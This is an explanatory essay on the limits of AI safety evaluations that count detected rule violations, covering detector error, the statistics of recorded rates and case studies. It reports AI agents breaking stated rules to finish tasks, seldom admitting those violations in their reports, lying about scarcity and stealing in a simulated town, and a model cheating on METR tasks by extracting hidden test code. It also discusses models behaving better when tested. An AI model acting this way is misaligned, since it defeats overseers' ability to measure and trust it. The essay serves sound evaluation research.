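# Do AI safety evaluations that count only detected violations measure safety?

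## What a count of recorded violations can tell us

An AI safety evaluation is a test that developers, researchers or government bodies run on an AI system to learn whether it behaves harmfully. In many of these tests, the evaluators state a rule, give the system tasks on which it could break that rule, and report how often it did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised tests that allow comparison between systems) and found that 79% of them rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions of this kind. People base decisions on these results. For example, *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, condenses violating responses into a single grade so that non-specialists can answer questions such as whether to release or buy a system.

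A *violation* is an act that breaks a rule the evaluation has stated, whether or not anyone notices it. The *recorded rate* is the share of runs in which the evaluation logged a violation, and the *true rate* is the share of runs in which a violation occurred. Evaluators publish the recorded rate, but their readers usually want to know the true rate, or how much harm the system will do once people use it.

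### How a count is made

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built the count in *Unfinished-Bench* with unusual care, which makes it a good example of the steps involved. They tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out work over many steps through software tools. Each of the 97 scenarios puts an agent inside a simulated organisation with staff, internal documents and a chat system. A user assigns an ordinary job in which one item is off limits, then leaves. In a task about research grants, for example, the finance procedure requires two signatures on a payment, and the payment has only one. The agent can complete each job in full only by touching the protected item, so it always has an opportunity to break the rule. It either stops short and reports back, or breaks the rule and finishes.

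After each run, a program inspects the tool logs and the state of the server and counts a violation if the protected item has changed. The score does not depend on the agent's reasoning or its final report. Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs, including control runs without a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the surrounding software kept prompting the agent to finish, the recorded violation rate ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

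A model can have a low violation rate because it doesn't do the task. One of the 12 models, gpt-oss-20b, often used none of the work tools, and some of its runs had no violations because it had not done the job. This was clear from the controls without a rule, where the model also failed to take the action the rule would have forbidden.

A program can easily check for a missing signature, but few rules are that easy to check. Most evaluations need a *judge*, a person or model that decides whether the system broke a rule by reading its outputs or a *transcript*, the full log of an AI agent's messages, reasoning and actions in one run. Others use a *monitor*, an automated system that watches an agent at work and flags suspected violations. Both kinds of detector sometimes miss real violations and sometimes flag clean runs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that the detector catches,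 and *specificity* is the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged.

Judges that catch more unsafe answers also tend to flag more safe ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven automated judges over the same set of labelled answers to risky Chinese-language prompts, and no judge was best both at catching unsafe answers and at sparing safe ones. Some violations also can't be seen in the transcript. An agent may email a file to a client who is barred from receiving it, when the bar is recorded only in a database the agent never consulted. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a benchmark of such cases. They read all 600 transcripts by hand and changed 32 of the labels that had come with the test cases.

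### Four uses of a count

A count can at least show what happened in these runs. If the server log shows that the payment went out, the violation occurred, and the model is capable of it under those conditions. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) calls this an existence claim and points out that it holds even if the model behaves quite differently elsewhere.

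Evaluators can also use a count to rank models. The detector does not have to be good for this, but it has to be about equally good on every model.

A count of violations can forecast how often they will occur in use only if the test resembles that use. Small features of a test can change the rate a great deal. Lee and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one with the rule in the user's instruction and one with it in an internal document that the agent would read while working. When nothing urged the agent to finish, the average violation rate was 4.7% with the rule in the instruction and 32.2% with it in the document. For the model Gemma 4 31B, the rates were 1.5% and 66.0%, and neither can be taken as its violation rate in general. Yu and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to write "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" and to avoid "probability". They also multiply a model's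 failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of the self-harm requests (97.8%) and the hateful requests (95.1%) in one benchmark, but hateful requests are more common, and the multiplication gives an expected exposure about seven times as high for them.

The most ambitious use of the count is as evidence of whether the model is disposed to violate rules. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Propensities depend on circumstances, and averaging over circumstances hides that dependence. Suppose one model breaks a rule at random in 5% of runs, whatever the circumstances, while another breaks it always and only when a deadline is close, which happens in 5% of runs. Both score 5%, but in an office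 where every deadline is close, the first would break the rule in 5% of its jobs and the second in all of them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes most current indicators of propensity as "mere aggregates". Its proposed replacement adapts item response theory, a statistical method psychologists use to infer people's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. Another option is *direct probing*, which tests for a disposition by questioning the model, changing its situation or examining its internals, instead of waiting for a violation.

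All of this concerns *construct validity*, psychologists' term for how well a score reflects the property its users claim to measure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) advises regulators that developers should publish and defend each assumption connecting an evaluation to a claim of safety. Where they cannot, nobody should infer anything beyond the specific tests. The paper addresses tests of dangerous capabilities, but its demand applies at least as well to violation counts, where one of the assumptions is a number that evaluators could measure.

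### From the recorded rate to the true rate

That number is the detector's error rate. Runs get into the record by two routes: a violation occurs and the detector catches it, or no violation occurs and the detector raises a false alarm. Adding the two gives

recorded rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an evaluation covers 1,000 runs, 5% of which contain a violation, and its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The detector catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 clean runs. The recorded count is 59, a rate of 5.9%. This is close to the true rate only because the 19 false alarms happen to make up for the 10 missed violations.

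Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards. Grouping the terms that contain the true rate turns the right-hand side into true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is 0.039 / 0.78, which is 5% again. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out its derivation and limits, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. The judge's error rates there come from comparing its labels with human labels on a batch of outputs called a calibration set.

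The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which causes most of its problems. If a detector flags violating runs and clean runs equally often, this denominator is zero and the record carries no information about the true rate. If the denominator is only slightly above zero, the formula magnifies every error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes this instability for AI judges. The correction can also give an impossible result. A detector with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 80% should flag at least 2% of runs even if no model ever misbehaves, so a recorded rate of 1% yields a "true rate" of about −1.3%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the error rates came from a calibration set that was unlike the test.

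Calibration sets also need to be larger than one might expect. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mostly because specificity was estimated from just 32 uninfected people.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for online content moderation. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 1,000 runs, it will record about 11 violations, ten of them false, so the recorded rate will be about eleven times the true one. A violation count can therefore be too high or too low. Undercounting deserves more of the attention in safety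 work, because somebody can reread a flagged run to catch a false alarm, but a missed violation leaves no flagged run to reread.

### How a count can put the worse model first

Missed violations distort comparisons most when the detector misses more violations from one model than from another. Suppose two models each go through 1,000 runs and the detector raises no false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
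|---|---|---|
| Violations that occurred | 20 | 60 |
| Share that the detector caught | 90% | 20% |
| Violations recorded | 18 | 12 |
| Recorded rate | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| True rate | 2% | 6% |

The published figures make Model B look a third safer than Model A, but it actually violates three times as often. More runs would not correct the order. With 100,000 runs each, the expected numbers of recorded violations would be 1,800 for Model A and 1,200 for Model B, and the wrong order would look statistically secure. In general, if the less safe model violates k times as often and there are no false alarms, the expected order is wrong whenever the detector is more than k times as likely to catch a violation by the safer model. Here k is 3, and the detector is 4.5 times as likely to catch a violation by Model A.

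The Rogan–Gladen correction restores the correct order only if evaluators measure sensitivity separately for each model. If they calibrate the judge on Model A and apply the resulting 90% sensitivity to both models, Model B's corrected rate becomes 1.3% and it still ranks ahead. Any shared sensitivity would leave the order unchanged, because dividing both recorded rates by the same number cannot change which is larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies the assumption behind a shared calibration, which is that the judge has the same error rates on every model.

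Lee and colleagues supply some evidence on whether a gap in sensitivity of 90% against 20% is realistic, although they gathered it for another purpose. They had a language model classify what agents wrote in their final reports after a violation. gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest violation rate for rules in documents, admitted the violation in 3 of 20 reports. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the models that seldom violated rules, admitted it in 9 of 10. A detector that read only the final reports and flagged only admissions would have had a sensitivity of about 15% on the first model and 90% on the second. The samples are tiny, and Lee and colleagues scored violations from server logs to avoid depending on what agents say. But the six models with many violations all disclosed them less than half the time, while the other six disclosed them in most cases, and a difference in that direction can reverse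 the models' ranking when only detected violations are counted.

### What a count of zero allows

A detector can also record nothing. Suppose each run has a chance *p* of producing a record. The chance of getting none in *n* independent runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its rate is at most 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

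For 1,000 runs without a recorded violation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the recorded rate, but the true rate may be higher. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, or here runs, but not for how thoroughly anyone looked, which here corresponds to the detector's sensitivity. If the detector catches 20% of violations, the bound on the true rate is 0.3% / 0.2, or about 1.5%. This holds whatever the specificity, since false alarms could only have added records, and there were none. At a sensitivity of 1% the bound rises to 30%, and at 0.3% it reaches 100% and excludes nothing. An evaluator who does not know the sensitivity therefore has no useful bound on the true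 rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true rate from a recorded rate of zero. It returns zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number if it is not. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*, from their own company's product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded check, and nobody had connected it to the AI judge that scored quality. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the gate had failed none of them. The 23 defects rest on one analyst's reading of one product, and phantom items in a shopping cart are hardly a safety hazard. Even so, the gate's zero could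 not show how many defects of this kind there were, because it would have recorded zero with 2 or with 200.

Even with a perfect detector, finding no violations can be weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries only 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm.

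### From harm in use to the recorded rate

Some harm is left out of a count before detection, because the evaluation has no rule against it. *Rule coverage* is the share of harmful conduct that the evaluation's rules name as a violation. Zhang and colleagues sorted 30 recurring defects in their ordering agent by type, and 15 belonged to types that had no heading on the judge's scoring sheet. These included failing to account for an allergy that a customer mentioned halfway through an order. The problem is general, since 81% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance.

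A model may also break rules at a different rate in tests than in real use. The *test-to-use ratio* is the true violation rate in the test divided by the true rate in comparable real use. It falls below 1 when a model behaves better under test. Possible causes include *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and *metagaming*, its reasoning about how it is graded or overseen, in tests, training or real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of real ones, a ratio of 0.2. If the developer had promised a rate of at most 10% in use, the test result would be within that limit even though the real rate was above it.

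The ratio can fall just as low without the model knowing it is being tested. In the runs where Lee and colleagues urged the agents to finish, the average violation rate was 8.5% for rules in the user's instruction and 43.6% for the same rules in documents. If a company keeps its rules in documents and an evaluator puts them in the instruction, the ratio is again about 0.2. The ratio can also exceed 1, because every task with a rule in that benchmark puts the goal in conflict with the rule, and ordinary office work presumably does so less often.

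Multiplying the factors together gives a chain from harm to record:

rate of harmful conduct in use × rule coverage × test-to-use ratio × sensitivity = recorded rate

Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of its runs in real use. The rules prohibit half of that conduct, so violations occur in 2.5% of runs. The model breaks the rules half as often under test, which lowers the rate to 1.25%. The detector catches 60% of those violations, so the evaluation reports a rate of 0.75%, or seven or eight violations per 1,000 runs. The actual rate of harmful conduct is nearly seven times the reported rate, although no single step cut the figure by more than half.

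The true rate of harm cannot be worked out from the recorded rate alone. A recorded rate of 0.75% could come from a model that does harm in 0.75% of runs, if the rules covered every kind of harm, the model behaved the same under test as in use, and the detector made no errors. It could also come from a model that does harm in 30% of runs, if the rules covered only a tenth of that harm, the model violated them half as often under test, and the detector caught half of the remaining violations.

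The arithmetic assumes that there are no false alarms and that the factors are independent. False alarms would add records that correspond to no harm, as would rules against harmless acts. Independence allows an average for each factor to be applied to every kind of violation, but real factors may well be correlated. If a model under test holds back mainly from blatant violations, the ones that remain are subtle, the detector catches fewer than 60% of them, and the recorded rate drops below 0.75%. The chain is best read as a list of places to look for missing harm, with a rough estimate of how much would go unrecorded at each.

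### The case for counting

One reason to count violations is that a count is repeatable. Lee and colleagues ran their agents in sealed software environments with a simulated clock, so another team can test a later model on the same 97 scenarios. The main rival method, *red-teaming*, is a deliberate search for conditions under which a model misbehaves, and it is much harder to repeat. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says in its guide to AI safety evaluations that red-teaming results vary with the testers' expertise and even their mood on the day.

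Anyone can also audit a count by looking in the log for the payment behind each recorded violation. A verdict that a model "seems deceptive" has no specific log entry to check.

The strongest argument for counting recorded violations is that the counts can show change over time. If an unchanged detector works equally well on two versions of a model, then by the recorded-rate formula, the difference between their recorded rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That multiplier is positive for any detector better than chance, so if the recorded rate falls by more than sampling noise, the true rate has fallen too, even if nobody has measured the sensitivity. For the same reason, a benchmark with an imperfect judge can still be worth running. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that its AI judges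 tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which inflates any single rate. But each system received the same requests twice, once worded plainly and once rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards), and the overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. If the judges make errors at the same rates in both conditions, false alarms cannot explain the rise. The comparison between model versions fails if the new version commits violations that the detector is worse at catching, which seems a real possibility when developers have trained that version against the detector's own flags.

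Finally, violations can be counted without knowing why the agent committed them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) aims to test for agents that understand a rule and choose to break it to meet a performance target. Showing that a particular run fits this description requires an argument about what the agent understood and what it was trying to do. Lee and colleagues did look into understanding, and found that in runs with urging, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. But their violation count does not depend on that finding. Releasing a payment with one signature missing counts as a violation whether the agent misread the procedure or ignored it.

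## Emergence World, a simulated town with no recorded crimes

In 2026 the startup Emergence AI let AI agents run a simulated town for about two weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents. The copies had the same buildings, roles, rules and starting resources, and differed only in the language model behind the agents. Four ran on one model each: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The software logged every action, 70,489 in total, and recorded no crimes in the Claude-only town. Angelo (2026) reported the results for *Fortune* under a headline that called Claude "the safest".

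The count of zero crimes is probably right, but it covers only three kinds of act in one run of one town, and the paper documents other misconduct in the Claude world that the count does not include.

### What counted as a crime

Agents in the town constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent began with three and could earn more by persuading its peers that it had achieved something, or steal them. Agents could act only by calling tools, and three of the more than 120 tools were for committing crimes: throwing a punch, taking another agent's credits and setting fire to a building. Akkil and colleagues included these three to confront agents with moral dilemmas.

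The count of *hard violations* includes only successful uses of these three tools. It excludes failed thefts and threats, although the town also had a tool for intimidation. Each agent's prompt described violence as criminal and theft as illegal and "not recommended". The prohibition on arson was rather weak. The tool's description called arson an extreme crime, then advised using the tool only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

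Some of the roles also encouraged misconduct. The agent Anchor's role was to provoke productive conflict, and the suggested methods included "physical confrontations". The role of Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, included the line "Take what you can". The violence in the Grok world began when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back. Some recorded crimes may therefore come from models acting out their assigned roles, and the count doesn't distinguish this from a disposition to do harm.

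The hard count should detect close to 100% of these three acts when they succeed, because a successful act, such as a punch, leaves an entry in the tool log. Akkil and colleagues also ran an AI classifier over every action in every world, and it flagged attempted crimes and mentions of crimes as well as completed ones. In the Claude world it flagged 29 actions, all for deception, so there is no sign that Claude agents tried and failed to steal or burn things.

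### Which world was the most violent?

Emergence AI's post about the study, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the headline totals. The last two columns below are calculated from published figures. An agent-day is one agent alive for one day.

| World | Crimes | Survival | Crimes per agent-day | Crimes per 100 actions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten alive after 15 days | 4.6 | 3.6 |
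| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead in about 4 days | At least 4.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days | At least 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten alive after 15 days | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it also had 150 agent-days, compared with at most 40 in the Grok world. The two worlds had about the same number of crimes per agent-day. If the Grok world lasted four days, its rate is a minimum, because agents who died early contributed less than four days each. That lifespan is approximate, and if the world lasted five days, the minimum would be 3.7 crimes per agent-day.

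The paper also gives the classifier's running totals by date, so the worlds can be compared at the same age. By 3 April, the last date with an entry for the Grok world, the classifier had flagged 414 actions there and 195 in the Gemini world. These totals overstate the number of crimes, because the classifier counted a diary entry about a theft as well as the theft. Still, Grok's total was more than twice Gemini's at that point, whereas the headline totals are higher for Gemini. An operator concerned with how much damage a town will suffer in two weeks should worry more about Gemini, but one concerned with how aggressive an agent is while it lasts has no reason to prefer Grok.

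GPT-5-mini has low numbers on every measure, but it would be odd to call that safety. Its agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and they cast no votes in the town's assembly. Like gpt-oss-20b in Lee and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-5-mini broke few rules partly because it did little.

Deaths also make the mixed world's crime count harder to interpret. Crimes there rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, according to the company's post. Two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%) in the paper's per-agent table, and the post reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal from the town. Losing either agent can flatten the curve even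 if no other agent behaves better.

The total for this world is uncertain. The post gives 352 crimes, but the violence, theft and arson columns in the paper's table add up to 237. The same table lists 28 arsons by Flora, while an appendix to the paper lists 56.

A total crime count also gives an assault the same weight as an arson. The Bosnian newspaper Avaz, in *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, broke the Grok world's 183 crimes down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. The per-agent table lists 55 arsons in the mixed world. If Avaz's breakdown is right, the mixed world had about nine times as many arsons as the Grok world but only somewhat more crimes overall.

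### Checking the rates per action

Akkil and colleagues divide crimes by actions, which looks like the fairest comparison, and use the results to argue that agents adapt to their neighbours. They report that Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and in 0.44% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed one. They attribute this tenfold drop to "normative suppression", meaning that the better-behaved majority restrained the Grok agents.

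The two percentages do not seem to count the same thing. If the Grok world's 183 crimes were 4.6% of its actions, it had about 4,000 actions. The same calculation gives about 12,900 for the Gemini world, 500 for the GPT-5-mini world and 16,700 for the mixed world. Subtracting these from the total of 70,489 leaves about 36,000 for the Claude world, or 3,600 per agent. But according to the paper, Kade, one of the Claude agents, took only 1,826 actions.

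The numbers fit much better if the rates for the single-model worlds come from the classifier's flags for violence, theft and arson, which totaled about 400 in the Grok world, 1,000 in the Gemini world and 23 in the GPT-5-mini world. On that assumption, the Claude world had about 2,000 actions per agent, close to Kade's figure. The percentages for the single-model worlds would then include attempts, threats and mentions of crimes, while those for the mixed world are based on the per-agent table of tool calls.

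If the rate counts only completed crimes, Grok's rate in its own world is about 2.1%, so the drop in mixed company is roughly fivefold instead of tenfold. The paper reports that Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, but on this count the rate in its own world becomes 3.6%, which would make the change a small rise. This reconstruction uses rounded percentages, and Kade may have been an unusually quiet agent. Grok agents still appear to have behaved better in mixed company, but the evidence that Gemini agents did is doubtful.

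Violation rates also vary a lot within a single model. Akkil and colleagues say violation rates follow the underlying model and not the role, but in the mixed world the three Gemini agents committed violations in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. Anchor, the agent whose role recommended physical confrontation, had the lowest rate.

### The lies in the Claude world

Akkil and colleagues call a second kind of misconduct *soft violations*, such as lying, vote-buying and blackmail. Agents commit these through ordinary speech, and they leave no distinctive entry in the tool log. To find them, the researchers sent the log to the classifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50 actions. They then checked each flag for deception, mainly against the ledger of credit transfers and the town's voting records.

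Most of the confirmed lies were false claims of scarcity. An agent would tell one peer after another that it had no credits left, would soon shut down and needed one credit, even though the ledger showed that it still had credits.

| World | Flags for deception | Confirmed lies | False claims of scarcity among them | False alarms | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
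| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the world with no recorded crimes had the most false claims of scarcity. The other 11 flags in the Claude world concerned two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see whether the population would believe them. The Claude agents had passed laws rewarding such tests, and Akkil and colleagues left these cases out of the total because it is debatable whether a sanctioned experiment is a violation.

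The classifier's raw flags were unreliable. In the Gemini world, it flagged one agent for fabricating a story that another agent, Anvil, had stolen five credits and committed arson, but the story was true. Half the flags in the Grok world were false alarms, and the Claude world had none, so the classifier's reliability varied between worlds.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the lies broke a rule. Its description of the set-up lists deception among the prohibited acts, but its definition of soft violations covers acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". The prompts and the town's original constitution, which the paper reproduces, forbid violence, theft and arson but contain no plain rule against lying. The crime count is zero whether the 18 lies were harmful conduct that the rules allowed or violations that the count was not built to detect.

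On the first reading, one can estimate rule coverage for each world, at least for the misconduct that the study confirmed. The Gemini world had 683 crimes and 5 lies, so the rules covered 683 of 688 acts, or 99%. In the Claude world, they covered none of the 18 acts. Unequal rule coverage distorts a comparison between models just as unequal sensitivity does. If the rules prohibit assault and arson but not begging under false pretences, they count the misconduct of a model that hits people and miss that of a model that lies when it begs.

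The Claude world is still no worse than the Gemini world. Asking for a credit one does not need is a much smaller harm than burning down a library, and 18 is far below 688. The Claude world does have a higher combined count of crimes and lies than the GPT-5-mini world, 18 against 2, but the GPT-5-mini agents were all dead within a week.

The number of lies also depends on how long a world survives. All 29 flags in the Claude world date from 7 April, the tenth calendar day of the run, or later. The Grok world had ended by then, and its four confirmed lies came earlier in its run than any flagged in the Claude world. Had Emergence AI stopped every world after nine days, the Claude world would have had no flagged lies as well as no recorded crimes. The Claude world had 0.12 false claims of scarcity per agent-day and the Grok world at least 0.10, a difference that means little with numbers this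 small. Akkil and colleagues add that the classifier counted one claim made to five peers as five flags, and that the 29 flags amount to about six episodes.

The audit covered only flagged actions, so it does not measure how many lies the classifier missed. Akkil and colleagues list several reasons to expect misses. The classifier received only the first 300 characters of an action's details and labeled each action without context from outside its batch. When a batch failed for technical reasons, the software recorded all 50 actions as innocent, which happened four times in the Claude world. The classifier is also from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world and may have been biased in their favor. The 18 lies are therefore a minimum, as are the totals for the other worlds.

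The Claude world's lead also depends partly on which claims can be checked against the ledger. A claim to have no money is easy to check, but a boast about having rewritten the ledger is not, because no tool could do that and the boast left no trace. If all nine uncheckable flags in the mixed world were real lies, that world would have 21 lies, but still only seven false claims of scarcity.

The paper gives less information about other soft violations. The Grok world had about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all the worlds, only two vote trades and no bribes were completed, so a count of completed deals would miss nearly all of the attempted corruption. The classifier also reported no hoarding of resources in any world, but Akkil and colleagues do not treat this as reassuring. They say a batch of 50 actions gives too little context to detect hoarding.

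### Did Claude agents turn to crime in mixed company?

The company wrote in its post that the Claude agents in the mixed world committed crimes, and that they began to intimidate and steal after living among other models. Donmez (2026) repeated this for the Anadolu news agency in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, describing "theft, coercion, and other misconduct".

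The mixed world had two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. The per-agent table lists no violations for Lovely and three for Kade in 4,122 actions, all against Flora. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and had twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from her twice. The paper's definition of crime excludes threats, so the only recorded crimes by Claude agents are Kade's two thefts, both in a single episode of retaliation. The post is right that a Claude agent broke the law, but the plural "agents" is wrong, and a reader of the post would expect far more crime than two thefts from someone who had burned down the thief's home.

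The episode still affects how to interpret the zero crimes recorded in the Claude world. Over some 20,000 actions, the rule of three would put the crime rate there at no more than about 0.015%. The two Claude agents in the mixed world exceeded that bound, with three violations in 8,168 actions (0.04%). But conditions differed between the two worlds. Nobody in the Claude world burned down anyone's home, so no Claude agent there faced that provocation.

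### From zero crimes to the safest model

Akkil and colleagues do not draw the conclusion in the headline. They say that they did not design the study to rank models, and that one reported run per world supports no statistical claims about rankings. To save money, they tested smaller models, which may behave differently from each company's best. They also concede that their crime counts are imperfect proxies for the underlying social concepts. Their main argument is that a single number leaves out too much. They use the Claude world as an example, writing that "a world clean on hard crime can still be the worst at honesty".

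They are less cautious when they define the crime count, writing that a high count under identical rules shows that the model, and not its environment, is the source of coercive behaviour. But the environments were identical only at the start. After the first punch in the Grok world, violence was part of its agents' environment, and each retaliation gave someone a reason for the next. Because the ten agents reacted to one another, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to ten. A single run cannot show how much of the Grok total came from the model and how much from an early fight that escalated.

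Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and says that each world's broad outcome stayed the same across runs, although the numbers varied. This is good reason to think the contrast between zero crimes and 683 is not due to chance. The difference between 683 and 183 could be, and nobody can tell without the counts from the other runs.

The zero count supports a comparison within this town. Given the same tools, shortage of credits and weak prohibitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the three criminal tools far less than Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast did. It also kept all ten agents alive, so early death or inactivity cannot explain its low count. Both results count in its favour, but judging it the safest model would also require evidence of how it behaves under red-teaming and how much harm it does in ways the rules don't cover.

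Emergence AI came closer to such tests in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a second study with seven worlds over 16 days, in which the researchers introduced phishing attacks and misinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. According to Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, the world with only Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, after the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. The early collapse may therefore be repeatable, although the 183 crimes that made it famous come from a single run.

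## METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and what agent transcripts show

Missed violations can distort measures of capability as well as safety, because an agent whose cheating goes unnoticed gets credit for solving the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as how long a person would need for tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time. The agent itself may finish those tasks much faster.

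METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the runs in which it had detected cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

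The estimates are so far apart because Sol cheated on the long tasks needed to tell whether its horizon is closer to ten hours or a hundred. After METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of those tasks, so it must have detected cheating in every run of them.

None of the three treatments measures how well Sol could do without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task by permitted means, although it may have cheated because that was quicker. Discarding the run bases the estimate only on tasks where Sol happened not to cheat. Counting it as a success fits the view that a working shortcut is a capability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reply that a benchmark exists to predict performance elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would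 still succeed if the environment changed slightly. A model that succeeded by copying the answer out of hidden source code would not, since real software jobs rarely come with a hidden answer.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon could not have settled the matter, because the result depends on which figure is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

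### How missed cheating changes the score

The 11.3-hour figure is cautious only if METR detected nearly all of the cheating, because the standard method counts cheating runs as failures when METR catches them and as honest successes when it doesn't.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of a certain length. It solves 30 honestly, gets the right answer by cheating in another 40, and fails the remaining 30. An evaluator who catches every cheat records a success rate of 30%. An evaluator who catches only half records 50%, so tasks of this length appear to be at the agent's time horizon. Missing those 20 cheats also lowers the recorded cheating rate from 40% to 20%, so the agent looks both more capable and better behaved.

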